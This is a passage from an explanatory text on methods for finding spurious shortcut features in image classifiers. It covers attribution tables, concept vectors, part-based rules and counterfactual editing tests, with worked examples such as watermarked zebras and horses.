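SpRAy groups all highlighted evidence, whether or not it is spurious. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, try to separate spurious evidence from the rest by comparing three networks. The first is the network being examined. The second is trained on the same task with balanced data, so a suspected shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, helps it less. The third is trained to predict the shortcut itself.

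For each image, the method ranks the cells of a grid by their importance to each of the three networks. A similarity between the first and third networks' rankings suggests a shortcut if it remains after allowing for what both share with the second. The method records which cells contribute to this similarity and does the same for useful evidence. It then sorts the resulting maps into, for example, eight recurring patterns.

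One test used a vision transformer trained to recognise blond hair on data in which hair colour correlated strongly with gender. The model was about 87% accurate overall on a balanced test set, but it misclassified nine of the ten faces that best matched one pattern. Nine of the ten people were men, and eight were blond. A single map for the whole dataset would not have revealed this group. However, Achara and colleagues chose to display the patterns with the highest error rates, and ten images are too few to estimate the group's error rate.

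A broader test used half of the test images to find patterns with high error rates and the other half to check them. The 20% of images with the highest predicted risk contained well over 20% of the errors. An auditor could therefore use the groups to decide which images to inspect first. But the method needs a suspected shortcut and labels for it, so it can't discover a feature nobody has thought of. The grid also works best when images are roughly aligned, as faces and chest X-rays are.

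### Naming the highlighted regions

A watermark that moves from corner to corner can still have its own column if software recognises it as a watermark each time. Hinns and Martens do this with Segment Attribution Tables. A segmentation model outlines named regions in each photograph, and any heatmap method, including LIME, supplies the importances. The value for region $i$ is the average importance of its pixels:

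$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\, A(x,y)$$

$A$ is the heatmap, $M_i$ is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the region. The method takes the absolute value of this average and combines regions with the same name across images. In an experiment on zebras and horses, three rows of the combined table were:

| Region | Average importance |
|---|---|
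| Watermark | 0.0135 |
| Mane | 0.0051 |
| Hooves | 0.0013 |

The average importance of a watermark pixel was therefore about 2.6 times that of a mane pixel. The regions differ in size, so the watermark's total contribution to the decision was not necessarily 2.6 times the mane's.

The user must also decide how to treat images in which a region is missing. Suppose the watermark appears in two of ten images with an importance of 0.5, while the eyes appear in all ten with 0.2. Averaging only over images that contain the region gives 0.5 for the watermark and 0.2 for the eyes. Counting a missing region as zero lowers the watermark to 0.1, below the eyes. The first method is better for finding rare shortcuts, and the second for describing which regions usually matter.

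Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs and trained a separate network for each proportion of marked images. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once at least 15% of the zebra training images had one, while accuracy remained fairly stable until the proportion exceeded 25%.

However, the conditions were favourable because every image used to make the tables had a watermark, and the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of 12 regions to look for. A real user might not think to list it. The segmentation model can also segment the images without a list, but then the result depends on what it detects and how finely it divides objects. If it never outlines the watermark, the table will have no row for it.

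Hinns and Martens also examined networks that recognise human actions. In the training data, climbing usually took place on rock and diving under water. They compared a biased network with one trained on more varied images. The second network gave the person more importance in all three classes shown. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables, so both networks still relied heavily on the surroundings.

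### Rules made of object parts

Rathore and Tadepalli describe a class by rules such as "head, wing and beak are enough". Their method first finds minimal sufficient explanations, as Shitole and colleagues did, but builds them from superpixels instead of square patches. It names these superpixels by matching each photograph to a similar one in which people have labelled the parts. For their bird and car collections, people labelled 15% of the images in each class.

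Each rule covers the images in which those parts were sufficient. A greedy procedure, similar to SP-LIME's, first picks the rule that covers the most images, then repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining images. Rathore and Tadepalli built the rules from 70% of the images and measured their coverage on the rest. They also tried spatial rules, such as "the head is above the body", which can combine several part rules. In their illustration, a rule naming the head and body covers 19% of the images, while the spatial rule covers 54%.

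Errors in the part names affect the rules. Across 158 classes, the method correctly named 84.3% of superpixels on average. If errors were independent, a set of three superpixels would have all its names correct only about 60% of the time. Rathore and Tadepalli also removed the background from their spatial rules because they considered it uninformative, although many spurious features are in the background.

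Coverage also doesn't make a rule specific to its class. "Head, wing and beak" may be sufficient for many kinds of bird, so a reader can't use the rule to predict which kind the network will choose. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that, for this reason, their explanations are not surrogate models.

### Concepts inside the network

Some features, such as stripes or a colour tone, have no clear outline. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, represents such a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. Delzer and Bender explain the procedure:

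1. Collect images with the concept and images without it, preferably all from the same class.
2. Record the activations $a$ that each image produces in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector $v$.
4. For an image of interest, multiply the gradient of the class score by this vector: $S = \nabla_a f_c(a) \cdot v$.

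A positive $S$ means a small step towards the concept would raise the class score. For example, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score for a class is the share of the class's images with a positive $S$. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive $S$ for "striped", the TCAV score is 0.9. It measures how often a step towards the concept would raise the class score but not by how much, because an $S$ of 0.001 counts the same as one of 10.

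TCAV needs internal activations, gradients and example images for every concept. If all the example images with a watermark show horses and all those without one show other animals, the concept vector may represent "horse" as much as "watermark". Delzer and Bender also cite evidence that noise can pull the linear classifier's direction away from the concept. The evidence they cite also suggests that a direction calculated from the covariance between activations and concept labels is more reliable.

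Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's channels instead of the user's examples. It passes the class score backwards as LRP does, but only through selected channels, which produces a separate heatmap for each one. In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a network that recognises smiles also relies on how bold a watermark is. If different channels respond to the mouth and the watermark, the method can show their contributions separately. Adding up each channel's contribution over many images would then rank the channels for the whole class.

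This requires full access to the network, and a person must still work out what each channel represents. Researchers assume that channels in deep layers often correspond to recognisable concepts, but one channel can respond to several things.

### Automatic searches for spurious features

Recent methods try to reduce this manual work. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the concepts in a vision transformer and the connections between them. It looks for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely occur with the class in unbiased data. The paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a standard ImageNet model. The search needs no human annotation but requires access to the network's internals.

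*LINE* (2026) uses a language model to describe what individual neurons respond to. In one comparison, it described the five most important features of each of six ImageNet classes, three of which depended heavily on spurious features. Its descriptions closely matched another method's for the other three classes.

*UNBOX* (2026) describes a class in words using only the classifier's output probabilities. For one vision transformer, it found that general typing scenes activated the class "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. For "baseball player", general signs of outdoor sport mattered more than anything specific to baseball. These findings suggest what to test on real photographs. Because they came partly from generated images, they don't show how many real predictions depend on those features.

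### Errors that survive aggregation

Combining explanations reduces random noise but not systematic errors. Averaging many RISE maps helps if they differ because of their random masks, but if Grad-CAM repeatedly highlights something the network can't use, the average will highlight it too. Clustering the Grad-CAM maps that were bright in the upper left of nearly every semiconductor wafer would probably produce a large, consistent group, and a user could mistake this consistency for evidence that the maps are faithful.

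The summary also describes only the images it includes. Hinns and Martens summarised the class "Chihuahua" from 100 selected photographs and found the eyes to be the most important region. Most ImageNet photographs of Chihuahuas show the dog facing the camera, so the result may not hold for dogs seen from behind. Adding more photographs of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not remove this limitation.

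### Testing a claim by editing many images

A claim such as "the source tag makes this classifier answer *horse*" predicts what will happen when someone changes the tag. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes this kind of check as counterfactual testing, in which one or a few factors change while everything else stays the same. For a whole class, the test has three parts:

1. Add the feature to many images that the classifier assigns to other classes, and count how many change to the class in question.
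2. Remove the feature from many images that the classifier assigns to the class, and count how many lose the label.
3. Repeat both edits with a neutral change of the same size and position, to measure the effect of editing itself.

For the added feature, the effect on class $c$ over $n$ images is:

$$E_c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i^{\text{feature}}) = c\right] - \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i^{\text{neutral}}) = c\right] \right)$$

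Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label. Suppose adding the tag changes the predicted label to "horse" for 300 of 500 car photographs, while adding a neutral line of text does so for 10. The effect is then (300 − 10)/500, or 58 percentage points.

Comparing images with and without a feature is weaker evidence than editing the feature out of an image. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that both of their classifiers recognised horses better in photographs with hurdles. The heatmaps suggested that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles, while the neural network relied on the horse and rider, which these photographs often showed from the front in mid-jump. Editing out the hurdles would help show whether a classifier used the hurdles themselves or this view of the horse and rider.

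They did run a large editing test on the padding around aeroplanes. Across all aeroplane images, the average "aeroplane" score fell when they replaced the repeated edge pixels with any other padding they tested. Random noise lowered it most and sky-blue padding least. They then tested about 4,700 images without the "aeroplane" label, and plain padding of a suitable colour raised the score. The effect was larger with padding at the top and bottom, where the heatmaps had been brightest. This is good evidence that padding influences the class as a whole, although an average score doesn't show how many labels changed.

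Hinns and Martens compared predictions on the same test photographs with and without watermarks. For the network trained with watermarks on 25% of the zebras, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points, although the watermark already ranked high in the tables. A feature can affect many scores without changing many labels. At the other extreme, the difference was 50 points, because the network classified every watermarked image as a zebra and every unmarked one as a horse.

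Achara and colleagues' results show why the neutral edit is important. They covered 12.5% of each image, choosing regions that their maps linked to the shortcut, regions linked to useful evidence, or random regions. The table shows how each choice changed a ResNet-50's accuracy gap between the best and worst groups of images, which should shrink if covering the shortcut works.

| Images | Original gap | Shortcut covered | Useful evidence covered | Random regions covered |
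|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 24.2 points | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Chest X-rays | 41.4 points | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Tissue samples | 39.8 points | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |

Covering the shortcut reduced the gap only for chest X-rays. Covering random regions there reduced it almost as much on average, so the X-ray result doesn't confirm that the shortcut contributed to the gap. Covering the regions linked to useful evidence widened the gap in all three cases, which suggests that those regions did matter. Achara and colleagues also warn that staining or scanner differences in tissue samples may affect the whole image, so covering a few regions can't remove them.

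Removing one feature may have no effect if another is enough for the label, as with the photograph of two cows. If the horse classifier accepts either a tag or a hurdle, adding the tag to photographs with neither would reveal the tag's influence, so the test needs to both add and remove features.
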